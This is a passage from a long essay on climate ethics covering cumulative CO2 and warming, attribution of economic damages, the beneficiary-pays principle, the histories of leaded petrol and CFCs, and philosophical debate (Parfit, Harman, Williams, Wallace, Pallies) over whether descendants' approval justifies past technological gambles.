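Warming rises almost in a straight line with the total amount of CO2 emitted. Each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the ocean and land also absorb a smaller share of it, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The IPCC puts the slope at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. This gives a simple formula:

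warming from CO2 = 0.45°C × total emitted ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes

The totals below are sums of yearly figures starting in 1850. The figures through 2024 come from Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), and those for 2025 and 2026 are the newest estimates from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

| Emitted by the end of | Total CO2, billion tonnes | Warming from it (likely range) | Warming from fossil fuels and cement only |
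|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 214 | 0.10°C (0.06–0.13) | 0.02°C |
| 1950 | 662 | 0.30°C (0.18–0.42) | 0.10°C |
| 1990 | 1,507 | 0.68°C (0.41–0.95) | 0.36°C |
| 2026 | about 2,840 | 1.28°C (0.77–1.79) | 0.86°C |

Clearing land for farming and logging, rather than burning coal, released about four fifths of the CO2 emitted by 1900, and fossil fuels became the larger source only around 1950. Estimates for land clearing are very uncertain, especially before the 1960s, so the fossil column is more reliable than the totals. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) explains that the newest budget raised estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because cement reabsorbs less CO2 than researchers had thought. This revision hardly changes the table, because the yearly figures up to 2024 do not subtract the reabsorbed CO2.

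The result is close to the 1.36°C of warming that Friedlingstein et al. attribute to all human activities in 2024. The two need not match, because methane and other gases add to the warming and particles in smoke offset part of it.

In the table, the coal and oil burned up to 1950, a period that includes the whole Industrial Revolution, electrification and two world wars, account for about a tenth of a degree of warming. Most of the warming came from the growth that followed, which weakens the common defence that fossil fuels built the industrial world.

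### What people knew, and when

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C. He thought the doubling would take thousands of years at the rate people were then burning coal, and he expected a warmer Sweden to be pleasant. In 2026, the CO2 concentration is 54% above its pre-industrial level.

In 1965 a panel of scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson warned that CO2 from fossil fuels might cause marked changes in climate by 2000. They suggested exploring ways to counteract the warming, such as spreading reflective particles on the ocean, but did not propose burning less fuel. In 1979 a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated for the US National Academy of Sciences that doubling the CO2 in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The foreword to the group's report warned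 that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and two years later most of the world's governments signed a treaty to prevent dangerous interference with the climate.

About 68% of the CO2 that people have emitted since 1850, including from land clearing, came after the 1965 warning, 57% after the 1979 Charney report and 47% after 1990. For fossil fuels and cement alone, the shares are about 80%, 70% and 58%. So most of the warming from CO2 comes from emissions made after scientists had warned governments about it. After 1990, no government could plausibly claim ignorance, but emissions since then make up most of the total only if land clearing is excluded.

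Cowen is therefore right that nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era had much idea of what it would change, but that ignorance excuses very little of the warming. A better excuse is that knowledge was unevenly spread. A driver in 1970 had probably never heard of the 1965 panel, but the oil company Exxon had scientists whose projections from 1977 onwards turned out to be largely accurate, while the company stressed the uncertainty in public.

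The later emitters also include hundreds of millions of people who were escaping poverty. China now produces 32% of fossil emissions, and India's are expected to rise by 4.4% in 2026. Many of these people knew about the warming in a general way but could not afford a better option.

### Putting a price on past emissions

In the widely cited paper *National attribution of historical climate damages* (2022), Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin estimated how much damage individual countries' emissions have done. They ran a simple climate model with everyone's emissions, then without one country's, and took the difference as that country's contribution to warming. They translated this into a temperature change for every other country, then used records of past growth and temperature to estimate the effect on incomes. In those records, growth tends to peak at an average temperature of around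 13°C and slow as temperatures rise above it, so warming tends to hurt hot countries such as India and help cold ones such as Canada.

By this method, American and Chinese emissions each cost the world more than $1.8 trillion in lost income between 1990 and 2014. The five largest emitters together cost it about $6 trillion.

Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026) extended the approach in Nature by treating each tonne emitted as a source of damage that continues for decades. They estimate that American emissions since 1990 have caused $500 billion of damage in India and $330 billion in Brazil. The ranges are wide, at $180 billion to $1.3 trillion for India and $110 billion to $820 billion for Brazil. They estimate that someone who took one long-haul flight a year over the past decade will have caused about $25,000 of damage by 2100, with a range of $6,000 to $77,000.

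*Quantifying Climate Change Loss and Damage*, the 2023 version of Burke and colleagues' work, estimated that past emissions will do at least ten times as much damage in the future as they had already done. Even if the United States paid India the full $500 billion tomorrow, it would still owe for the damage the same CO2 will do to Indians later in the century. Burke and colleagues also find that the longer people wait to remove CO2 from the air, the less damage the removal prevents. The Global Carbon Project calculates that a year of removal by new methods, which exclude tree planting, currently offsets less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions.

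The main dispute about these figures is whether an economy recovers after a hot year. If heat cuts a country's output by 1% this year and the country returns to its old path next year, it loses 1% of one year's output. If it instead grows from the lower level and never catches up, it loses about 1% every year, or roughly 30% of a year's output over three decades. The data do not clearly show which is right. Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested 800 plausible statistical models in 2021. The best models with lasting effects on growth were compatible with anything from a loss of 84% of world output in 2100 to a gain of 359%. The best models without lasting effects gave losses of 1 to 3%.

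The estimates can also depend on a few bad data points. A 2024 study in Nature by Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues found that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19% loss of income by mid-century. Critics, including Burke's collaborator Solomon Hsiang, then showed that faulty figures for Uzbekistan in the 1990s had a large effect on the results, and the study was withdrawn in December 2025.

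The discount rate determines how much future damage counts against money today. At 2% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14. At 3%, it counts as about $5. A higher rate makes the cost to descendants look smaller, but they suffer the same damage.

It is still clear that warming has done damage, and few if any methods would show that it has benefited India. But the dollar estimates are much less certain than the figures for tonnes emitted and degrees of warming, and they leave out most harms that national income does not measure, such as deaths, lost species and islands that become uninhabitable.

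### Do descendants still gain?

The usual reply is that descendants have inherited the wealth along with the warming, and that the wealth is worth far more. In its simplest form this is plausible. *Quantifying climate change Loss and Damage*, a 2024 talk by Hsiang, Burke and colleagues on the same research, puts the damage from a tonne of CO2 at $231. Multiplied by emissions of 37 billion tonnes a year, that comes to $8.5 trillion, or 8% of world output. World output is therefore about $2,900 for every tonne emitted, roughly twelve times the damage. If the choice were between fossil fuels and no modern economy, fossil fuels would be the better choice.

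But that is the wrong baseline for most of the emissions, because people in 1990 already had industry and were deciding how to power it for the next few decades. The damage from a tonne should be compared with the cost of avoiding that tonne, which is often far below $2,900. In 2022 the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions estimated that measures costing $100 a tonne or less could cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions by at least half from their 2019 level by 2030.

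The formula above gives a rough estimate of what an earlier switch would have achieved. People emitted 28.6 billion tonnes of CO2 in 1990. If they had cut emissions by an equal amount each year to reach zero in 2050, they would have emitted about 840 billion tonnes after 1990. Adding the 1,507 billion tonnes already emitted gives 2,350 billion tonnes, and a peak warming from CO2 of about 1.06°C. Actual emissions have already caused about 1.28°C and are still rising.

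The evidence is mixed on whether people could have made that switch and stayed as rich. France raised the nuclear share of its electricity from under a tenth in the early 1970s to about three quarters by 1990 without becoming poor, mostly because it wanted to import less oil. Friedlingstein et al. count 35 countries, producing 27% of the world's fossil emissions, whose fossil emissions fell between 2015 and 2024 while their economies grew, up from 18 in the decade before. But most of these countries were already rich, some had moved heavy industry abroad, and they could buy solar panels that would have been extremely expensive in 1990. The price fell partly because Germany and others paid for panels before they were competitive.

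A faster switch in 1990 would therefore have cost more than one today, and poor countries could not have paid for it alone. The case for an alternative to fossil fuels is weaker still for earlier dates. Nobody in 1900 had a reactor or a solar cell, and a society without coal probably would not have invented either.

Averaging the gains also hides who received them. A retired engineer in Ohio inherited more of the wealth from the fossil fuel era than a rice farmer in Bangladesh, who will probably bear more of the warming. The farmer has benefited too, from vaccines, fertilizer and phones, but he would have had these even if the world had warmed more slowly.

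### Should those who benefit pay?

Even if the engineer accepts that the farmer has lost out, he can still say that he did not burn the coal of 1920 and could not have stopped it. The usual principle in environmental law, that the polluter should pay, does not make him liable for that pollution, because the polluters are dead.

In *Historical Emissions and Free-Riding* (2004), the philosopher Axel Gosseries argued that people who enjoy the wealth from their ancestors' emissions, while people elsewhere suffer the damage, are free-riding, much like a passenger who travels without a ticket. On his account, the heirs need not be guilty of anything. Even if their ancestors were blameless because they did not know about the harm, the heirs hold a gain that came at someone else's expense and owe up to its value.

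Edward Page has developed this idea, known as the beneficiary pays principle, in work including *Give it up for climate change* (2012). He draws on unjust enrichment, the legal idea that someone who has gained at another's expense may have to give up the gain, even if they did nothing wrong. For example, if a bank credits your neighbour's wages to your account by mistake, you cannot keep the money.

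The most familiar objection is that nobody asked for the benefit. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a loudspeaker and take turns entertaining the street. He denied that someone who had enjoyed the broadcasts from his window owed them a day of entertainment in return. Gosseries's supporters can answer that the neighbours chose to provide the entertainment, while the Bangladeshi farmer never volunteered to subsidize anyone. This seems right, and it makes the bank example a closer analogy than the loudspeaker.

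Another objection, pressed by Simon Caney, is that nobody now alive would have been born without industrialization, so it cannot have made them better off than they would otherwise have been. This is a version of the non-identity problem, the puzzle that a choice which changes who is born can have a bad result without making anyone worse off. If the objection works, it counts against the farmer's complaint as much as against the engineer's debt.

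A more practical difficulty is that the size of the debt depends on what the polluter could have done instead. A factory owner might dump waste on a neighbour's land, leaving a clean-up bill of £150,000 and a profit of £100,000 that his granddaughter inherits. If he could not have run the factory without dumping, she owes £100,000, and the neighbour's family has to pay the other £50,000. If he could have bought a filter for £20,000, dumping saved him only £20,000, so she owes only that, even though he behaved worse by dumping when he had an alternative.

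The principle therefore suits old emissions, by people with no warning and no alternative, better than recent ones. It is not needed for recent emissions, which make up most of the fossil total, because the polluters can pay, apart from those who were too poor to have had a real choice. Someone who was 18 when the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990 is now 54, and most of the governments and companies that were emitting then still exist.

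### Leaded petrol

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written widely about technology, groups leaded petrol and CFCs with asbestos and the pesticide DDT in *Which Future?* (2026). In his account, the inventors meant to help, early critics got "little traction" and millions suffered. The grouping makes sense, especially as the same man developed both leaded petrol and CFCs, but the critics of CFCs were much more successful than the critics of lead.

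Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead prevented knocking, a fault in which fuel ignited too early in the cylinder and limited the engine's power. Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in 1923. The next year five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after breathing tetraethyl lead, and dozens more fell ill, some with hallucinations. At a government conference in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning from exhaust would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. A committee studied drivers and garage workers for a few months, saw no good reason for a ban and recommended further research, which the government did not carry out.

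Scientists paid by the lead industry did most of the research on lead's health effects for the next forty years. Their leading figure, Robert Kehoe, maintained that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that ordinary Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

The damage from leaded petrol was too small to see in any one child. In a pooled analysis of seven studies, published in 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues found that a rise in children's blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about 3.9 IQ points. A further rise from 10 to 20 was associated with a loss of only about 1.9 more. The first few micrograms do the most harm, so exposing everybody to a moderate amount did more damage than poisoning a few people badly.

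Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben used such findings in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022) to estimate the total IQ loss in the United States. They took children's blood lead levels from national surveys, which began in the 1970s, and inferred earlier levels from how much leaded petrol Americans had bought. They calculated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, an average of about 2.6 each, and that people born between 1966 and 1970 had lost nearly 6 on average.

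These figures rest on the assumption that lead caused the lower scores. Children who lived by busy roads were often poor, and poverty also lowers scores. In a study in Dunedin, New Zealand, lead levels had little to do with family income, so poverty is less likely to explain the result. Each additional 5 micrograms at age eleven went with an IQ about 1.6 points lower at 38, which supports a real but somewhat smaller effect. Paint and old pipes also exposed children to lead, so petrol cannot account for the whole loss.

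American regulators began to limit lead in petrol in 1973, and from 1975 new cars needed unleaded fuel because lead ruined their catalytic converters. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it at petrol stations, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning.

Lead behaves less like a stock pollutant than CO2 does. Some remains in roadside soil and in the bones of people who breathed it, and a pregnant woman can pass it to her child. But the air cleared quickly, and average blood lead in young American children fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to under 1. Leaded petrol mainly harmed people who were children while it was on sale. Many of them are still alive and will not regain the IQ points they lost.

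### CFCs

In 1928 Midgley led the team that chose chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as a coolant for refrigerators. They were safer than other coolants of the time, such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which were poisonous and sometimes leaked into kitchens. CFCs were neither flammable nor poisonous, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. They are so stable that they stay in the air for decades to a century, which makes them a stock pollutant too.

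In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where they end up. CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and then gives it up again, which frees the chlorine to start over:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

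One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another substance binds it. Molina and Rowland had described a mechanism but had not measured any loss of ozone. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were the cause of the loss. The protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required a full phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

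The UN's 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. People born long after CFC spray cans went out of use will live under a thinner ozone layer, so CFCs passed harm on to later generations, but that harm is limited and shrinking. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol will prevent 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

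### Why governments caught one harm sooner

Governments agreed to limit CFCs 13 years after the first warning. The first American limits on lead in petrol came 48 years after the first warning, and the rest of the world took nearly half a century more.

Part of the difference was that ozone loss was easier to measure than lead pollution. The loss was large and appeared in one place, where British scientists had been recording ozone since the 1950s, so they could compare it with past levels. There was no such record for lead, and by the time anyone looked carefully, every child in the country was breathing it, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Patterson had to reconstruct natural levels from the chemistry of rocks and seawater.

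Money mattered at least as much. About twenty companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, opposed regulation for years, but it expected to sell the substitutes and came to support international limits in 1986. The makers of tetraethyl lead depended on the additive for their business. Ethanol also prevented knocking, but they could not patent it. They also had a near monopoly on research into the additive's safety, which CFC makers never had because Molina and Rowland worked at a university.

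The Montreal Protocol also encouraged reluctant countries to join. It restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries ten more years to comply, and from 1990 paid for their conversion from CFCs. Scientists kept monitoring the atmosphere, and in 2018 they noticed that the concentration of one CFC was falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions dropped again within about two years.

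Fossil fuels combine the worse features of leaded petrol and CFCs. Their industry disputed evidence of harm, as the lead industry did, and the carbon dioxide they release stays in the atmosphere for a long time, as CFCs do. They are also far harder to replace than either, because they supply most of the world's energy, whereas replacing CFCs in refrigerators required only a different gas.

Nielsen ranks CFCs and climate change as serious harms that do not threaten civilization. For CFCs, that ranking reflects a history in which governments acted. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, and two thirds of its ozone layer was gone by 2065. Chance also helped, because the chemical industry could have developed compounds of bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with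 Molina and Rowland, pointed this out in his Nobel lecture. He thought that bromine compounds would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew to look for it.

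## What it means that descendants approve

The rice farmer in Bangladesh and the retired engineer in Ohio both inherited the effects of the fossil fuel era without having any say in it. According to the argument from past gambles, people like them are, on the whole, glad of what earlier generations did, and their gladness shows that the gambles were right. Surveys give some evidence that people are glad, but no survey could settle whether this shows the gambles were right.

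### How glad are they?

In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries whether life for people like them was better or worse than fifty years before. Across the countries, a median of 43% said better and 38% said worse. In Vietnam 88% said better, compared with 10% in Venezuela. Americans split almost evenly, with 37% saying better and 41% saying worse.

These answers reflect recent politics more than technology. Vietnamese respondents were comparing 2017 with 1967, when their country was at war, and Venezuelans were living through an economic collapse. Americans already had cars, antibiotics and televisions in 1967, so the American answers are little evidence of whether the Industrial Revolution was worth it. Respondents under fifty were also comparing the present with a time before they were born.

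Survey questions about particular technologies are more relevant. In 2018 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, surveyed more than 140,000 people in over 140 countries and found that 79% thought vaccines were safe and 92% thought it was important for children to have them. One in three people in France disagreed that vaccines are safe, while almost everyone in Bangladesh thought they were. Perhaps people who have seen measles value the vaccine more than people who have only heard about its side effects. If so, approval of a technology may fade as it solves the problem it was made for.

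Opinion on nuclear power changes faster than the evidence. In Gallup's polls, support for nuclear energy among Americans rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025, although the safety record of American reactors barely changed. Gallup suggested in 2016 that cheap petrol had made people worry less about energy supplies. People's approval of the reactors they inherited can therefore depend on fuel prices when they are polled.

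Most people also say they are at least moderately satisfied with their lives, according to a compilation of seven large surveys covering 1.3 million people in 51 countries, which Daniel Pallies cites in *Pessimism and Procreation*. Pallies admits that such figures are only indirect evidence of whether people approve of having been born. He also notes that more than 15% of American adolescents had seriously considered suicide within a year.

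None of this amounts to endorsement, which requires people to know whom a technology harmed and how, and to approve of it anyway. Pollsters who ask whether life has improved rarely tell respondents first about harms such as the death rate in industrial Manchester. Even so, most people who knew the history probably wouldn't want to undo vaccination or industrialization. Suppose, then, that descendants do endorse both.

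### Success after a reckless choice

A drunk driver who gets home safely was still reckless, but the example may seem too easy because nobody gained from the drive. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gives a harder one in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. He imagines that he drives drunk and crashes, and you lose a leg. A year later war breaks out, and with two legs you would have gone to the front and died. The crash saved your life, and you might well be glad it happened. Parfit says he is still to blame, because blame depends on the effects a person could predict, and he could predict only that he might hurt somebody.

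People do judge by results, and it is hard to see how they could stop. Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck* (1979) compares two equally drunk drivers who swerve onto the pavement. One kills a pedestrian and the other hits no one, and almost everyone blames the first far more. Nagel thought political gambles worked in a similar way. If the American Revolution had ended in a bloody defeat and harsher rule, he argued, Washington and Jefferson would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for what they had brought on their countrymen.

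Bernard Williams, whose paper of the same name prompted Nagel's, used the example of a simplified version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he has the talent. Williams held that if anything can justify the choice, it is success, which Gauguin cannot foresee when he decides. He added that if Gauguin is injured on the voyage and never paints, his project fails without showing that he was wrong to try, but if he reaches Tahiti and paints badly, nothing is left to justify the choice.

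Williams's paper is probably the best philosophical support for judging gambles by their results, but it supports the argument from past gambles less than it seems to. He thought Gauguin's family could justly reproach him even if his painting succeeded. His distinction between kinds of luck also means that some later improvements don't count in favor of the original gamble. Scarlet fever, for example, became milder in the late nineteenth century for reasons that apparently had nothing to do with industry, so the mill owners deserve no credit for the children who survived as a result. Above all, a generation deciding whether to take a risk can't yet judge it by its results, just as Gauguin couldn't before he had painted anything.

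Nagel's essay helps even less. He described a conflict in ordinary morality, where we believe we can judge people only for what they control but habitually judge them for much else, and he did not claim to have resolved it. We blame one of his two drivers more than the other, but neither was entitled to drive.

### People who would not otherwise exist

An old gamble is usually one of the causes of its descendants' own birth. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*, points out that if your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, that child would have grown from different cells and would not have been you. Any policy that changes how people live also changes whom they marry and when they conceive, so with each generation more people owe their existence to it. After a century or two, Parfit thinks, this is true of everyone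 in the community. He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

Without the mills, the labourer's great-grandchild, born in Manchester around 1894, would probably never have existed, because his great-grandparents would not have met. If he says he is glad that Britain industrialized, he partly means that he is glad to be alive, and he would have that reason to be glad however badly industrialization had been managed.

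Parfit cites the real case of a British politician who welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. A middle-aged man wrote angrily to *The Times* that his mother had been fourteen when he was born, and that although they had both struggled at first, he valued his life now. He was outraged at the idea that he should not have been born. Parfit answers that the politician had in effect implied this, and was right. The man can waive any complaint on his own behalf because he is glad to be alive, but it would still have been better if his mother had waited, since she could have given another child a better start.

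Parfit tested whether it matters that no particular person is worse off by imagining two medical programmes, only one of which could be funded. The first tests pregnant women for a condition that will disable the child they are carrying unless they have a simple treatment. The second tests women who are planning to conceive for a condition that causes the same disability but disappears within two months if they wait. With either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without the disability instead of with it. If the government cancels the first programme, the children born disabled could have been healthy, but if it cancels the second, they would otherwise never have existed, since their mothers would have waited and had different children. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, and reported that more of the people he knew agreed than disagreed.

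If he is right, what matters is how well off future people will be, whoever they are. We cannot measure this by the gladness of actual descendants, since they are only one of the possible populations. Judging British industrialization would mean comparing the people who grew up after it with those who would have grown up after a slower or better-managed version, and nobody can ask the second group because they never existed.

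A defender of gambles can use the non-identity problem to support them. Parfit describes a community that chooses a Risky Policy on energy, which raises living standards a little for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. Those people would never have existed under the safe policy, and their lives were worth living until the catastrophe. The choice was therefore worse for none of them, so anyone who thinks that every wrong must have a victim has to conclude that it was not wrong. Parfit rejected that conclusion, but he was so worried about encouraging indifference to the distant future that he was "tempted to suppress the argument", as he admitted in a passage quoted in *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology*.

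But the defender would lose more than he gained. If bringing people into existence does not benefit them, industrialization did not benefit the great-grandchild by leading to his birth, and his birth gives him no reason to thank the people who began it. If bringing people into existence does benefit them, almost any policy that leads to lives worth living benefits the people born under it, including a policy of building no mills. Either way, the fact that a descendant is glad to exist gives no reason to prefer one history to another.

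This difficulty does not apply to all approval. A girl vaccinated against measles at age one already exists, and she would have been the same person without the vaccine. When she grows up and approves, she is comparing two courses her own life could have taken. This is another reason vaccination is the optimists' most favourable case, though her approval covers only what the vaccine did for her, not the whole history of its development.

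### Loving what a mistake produced

Looking back can mislead even when the same person would have existed either way. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) imagines parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby an implant that would let him hear. They know deaf adults who would not want to have been cured, because deafness has shaped their friendships and characters. Those adults' parents love them as they are. The baby's parents foresee that if they refuse the implant, they will one day be glad they did, so they conclude that they should refuse it.

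Harman thinks their reasoning is bad, although the gladness they foresee would be perfectly reasonable. The reasoning relies on a principle that sounds sensible:

- If you can reasonably expect to prefer something later, reasonably and with judgement no worse than you have now, then you should prefer it now.

A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs aim at the truth and the truth about a given matter does not change. But preferences depend partly on whom we love, and that changes. In twenty years the parents will love a particular deaf adult. They do not yet love him in that way, so they do not yet have the reasons that love will give them. Harman also assumes that it is better for a child to be able to hear, which she grants is controversial, but her diagnosis of the mistake does not depend on it.

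People can often foresee that they will be glad whichever choice they make. A fourteen-year-old who has a baby will love it and be glad she had it, but if she waits, she will love a different child and be glad she waited. Harman argues that this does not make both choices reasonable, because waiting is so much better. Nor can the girl decide by asking which choice would make her gladder. Harman describes a woman with four children and barely enough money, who knows that a fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad of it, more than she would have been of not having it, because prudence "does not stir the same passion" as love.

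Nations become attached to their histories in much the same way. If Britain had industrialized fifty years later, with proper sewers, its people would have had their own railways, novels and football clubs and been glad of them. They might have been horrified by the idea of industrializing faster if it meant that nearly half the children in Manchester died before they were five.

R. Jay Wallace develops the same thought in *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), a summary of his book. He defines full regret as a preference that the past had gone differently, strong enough to commit a person to changing it if she could. Affirmation is the opposite preference, and nobody can hold both towards the same event. If a young mother affirms her child's existence, she is committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it, including her decision to conceive. Wallace calls this the affirmation dynamic.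 She cannot fully regret the decision, but he denies that this justifies it after the fact, and he also denies that the choice made by Williams's Gauguin can be justified in this way.

Wallace extends the dynamic beyond a person's own choices. He argues that people who love expensive pursuits such as opera or university research are committed to affirming the unjust societies that made them possible, and he calls this the bourgeois predicament. People who love their children may be committed to affirming wars and massacres without which those children would not exist. Wallace regards this as a modest form of nihilism.

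Saul Smilansky draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Morally, should we prefer never to have existed?* He also holds that we could not have existed without past calamities. But he sees a strong case that we ought to wish that slavery, the First World War and the Holocaust had never happened, even though we would then never have lived. Sean Johnson's *Morally, we should prefer to exist* defends the opposite conclusion. This disagreement about what a decent person should wish for does not help the argument from past gambles. Wallace thinks we cannot avoid affirming terrible events, but neither he nor Smilansky thinks that this makes the events right.

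An optimist can fairly answer that not all gladness comes from attachment. Pallies offers a way to set attachment aside. He imagines that a person nearly went home from hospital with the wrong family, and that the other life would have been better for him. Pallies expects that most people would not wish for the swap, because they love the family they have. But a soul waiting in heaven, with no attachments yet, would have no reason to choose the worse life. Such a soul would surely prefer a world with vaccines to one without them, and would probably prefer modern industry to subsistence farming. She would also have to allow for the chance of being born in a Manchester cellar in 1840, and she would ask why nobody had offered her the same industry with cleaner water, a question that descendants who approve of industrialization seldom ask themselves.

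### Those who left nobody to ask

Suppose a new technology enriches fifty families in a town and ruins another fifty. The prosperous families each raise four children, and the ruined ones, who lose more children to hunger and disease, each raise one. If every child later judges the technology by how their own family fared, 200 out of 250 will approve. The technology helped and ruined equal numbers of families, but the surviving children will favour it by four to one. Families whose children all died will not be counted.

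Historians can partly correct for this by counting the dead in burial registers and reading what people who lost out wrote, as Jane Humphries did with working-class autobiographies. But the autobiographers had survived childhood and learned to write, so this source overrepresents the fortunate. Statistics on infant deaths include the children who died, but we cannot learn from them what those children would have thought of the trade-off.

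Most groups who suffered have descendants, and many of those descendants are glad of how their own lives turned out. Keith Richburg, an American journalist descended from enslaved Africans, reported from Rwanda and Somalia in the 1990s. In a 1997 book he wrote that he was thankful his ancestor had survived the crossing in chains, because otherwise he would have been born into the Africa he had seen. Many readers were angry with him, though he had not defended slavery. He was glad about his own life, and he had no power to forgive the slave traders on his ancestor's behalf.

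His example makes the problem worse for the argument from past gambles. Counting the descendants of victims would raise the number of people who approve, but none of that approval would come from the people who were harmed.

### What approval can still show

People could hardly plan their lives without treating future gladness as evidence of what to choose. Harman points out that she can reasonably decide to work on a paper instead of seeing a film because she will be glad tomorrow that she did. She will be glad because working is the better choice, so her gladness is evidence that it is. She lists several things that make gladness unreliable, including misleading evidence, love for someone the choice produced, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. All of these affect descendants looking back on industrialization much more than they affect an adult who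 approves of her measles vaccination.

Harman also leaves open a stricter test, that perhaps you should do something if you would be glad to have done it and would also regret not having done it. Smallpox eradication seems to pass. If smallpox still existed in 2026, people would bitterly regret that their grandparents hadn't ended it when they could have done so for $300 million. It is much less clear that people in a country that had put off railways for thirty years would regret the delay. The test at least covers both outcomes, while surveys can reach only the people living in one.

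Pallies makes the best case that approval we foresee can also affect what we are allowed to do. In one example, you are watching a meteor shower and would like your father's company. He is ill, and waking him will make him feel worse, but you know him well enough to be sure he will be glad you did. Pallies thinks you may wake him, because his approval weakens the reason against hurting him, but it gives you no further reason to wake him. On this view, descendants' approval could at most make it permissible for a generation to take a risk, so it could not support Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation to our children.

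Pallies sets limits on when expected approval can justify a harm, and large technological gambles run into all of them. You need good grounds for expecting the approval. Nobody had such grounds in 1760, and Tyler Cowen's "radical agnosticism" would rule them out for any radical technology. The harm must also not be too severe, so you may not put your father through a week of agony to let him see some meteors. His approval also counts for little if he gives it only because he does not know what losing the sleep did to him.

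Pallies's example also meets a condition he has no need to state, that the person who approves is the person who bore the harm. The father who approves is the same man who feels ill the next day. Industrialization does not meet this condition, because the labourer of 1830 bore the hardship and his great-grandchild approves of it.

Approval can therefore be evidence that life went well for the people who give it, but it is not consent or permission. People consent beforehand, when they can still refuse. Parfit describes a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient from blindness but leaves a facial scar, and he agrees that the surgeon needs no consent. But the surgeon knows that the operation will leave this patient better off. Someone who gambles with a whole society doesn't know that it will end up better off, and future people can't tell him to stop.

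### Toiling for later generations

Some defenders of technology would drop the language of consent and say that people have always worked for their successors. Immanuel Kant found this troubling. In his 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, he called it strange that people's "toilsome labor" seems to benefit only later generations, and he compared the earlier ones to builders who never live in the house. He still thought it unavoidable, because a single life is too short to develop human reason fully and each generation has to pass on what it has learned.

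Kant attributed the arrangement to Nature and said that the ancestors laboured for their successors unintentionally. This matters morally, because nobody wrongs the builders if the house is a by-product of their ordinary efforts to feed themselves. But a year after the essay, Kant wrote that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and a planner who decided that one generation should suffer so that a later one could prosper would be doing that.

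John Rawls partly answered Kant's worry in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Later generations can do nothing for us in return for what we do for them. Rawls thought this was not unjust, because nobody can change the direction of time, but that the way institutions deal with it can be just or unjust. He objected to any rule that would demand heavy sacrifices from poor people for the sake of much richer people later. Instead, he proposed that each generation save a fair amount, enough to establish just institutions and keep them going. By that standard, taxing the mill owners of 1840 to build waterworks would have been fair saving. Letting the spinners' children lose their health was unfair, because the spinners were poorer than the people who would benefit and had no vote.

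Parfit's Risky Policy illustrates the wrong of using later people for the sake of earlier ones, and burning coal after 1990 is the nearest real case. There is a serious defence of burning it, at least where the average descendant is concerned. If descendants will be much richer than we are, they can bear some of the burden and still be richer. Parfit accepted something like this for resources. He thought that a community does its successors no injustice by using up a resource if they will still be better off than it is, though there may be other reasons against doing so. The defence fails for the Bangladeshi farmer's grandchildren, who may well be poorer in 2080 than the people who burned the coal.

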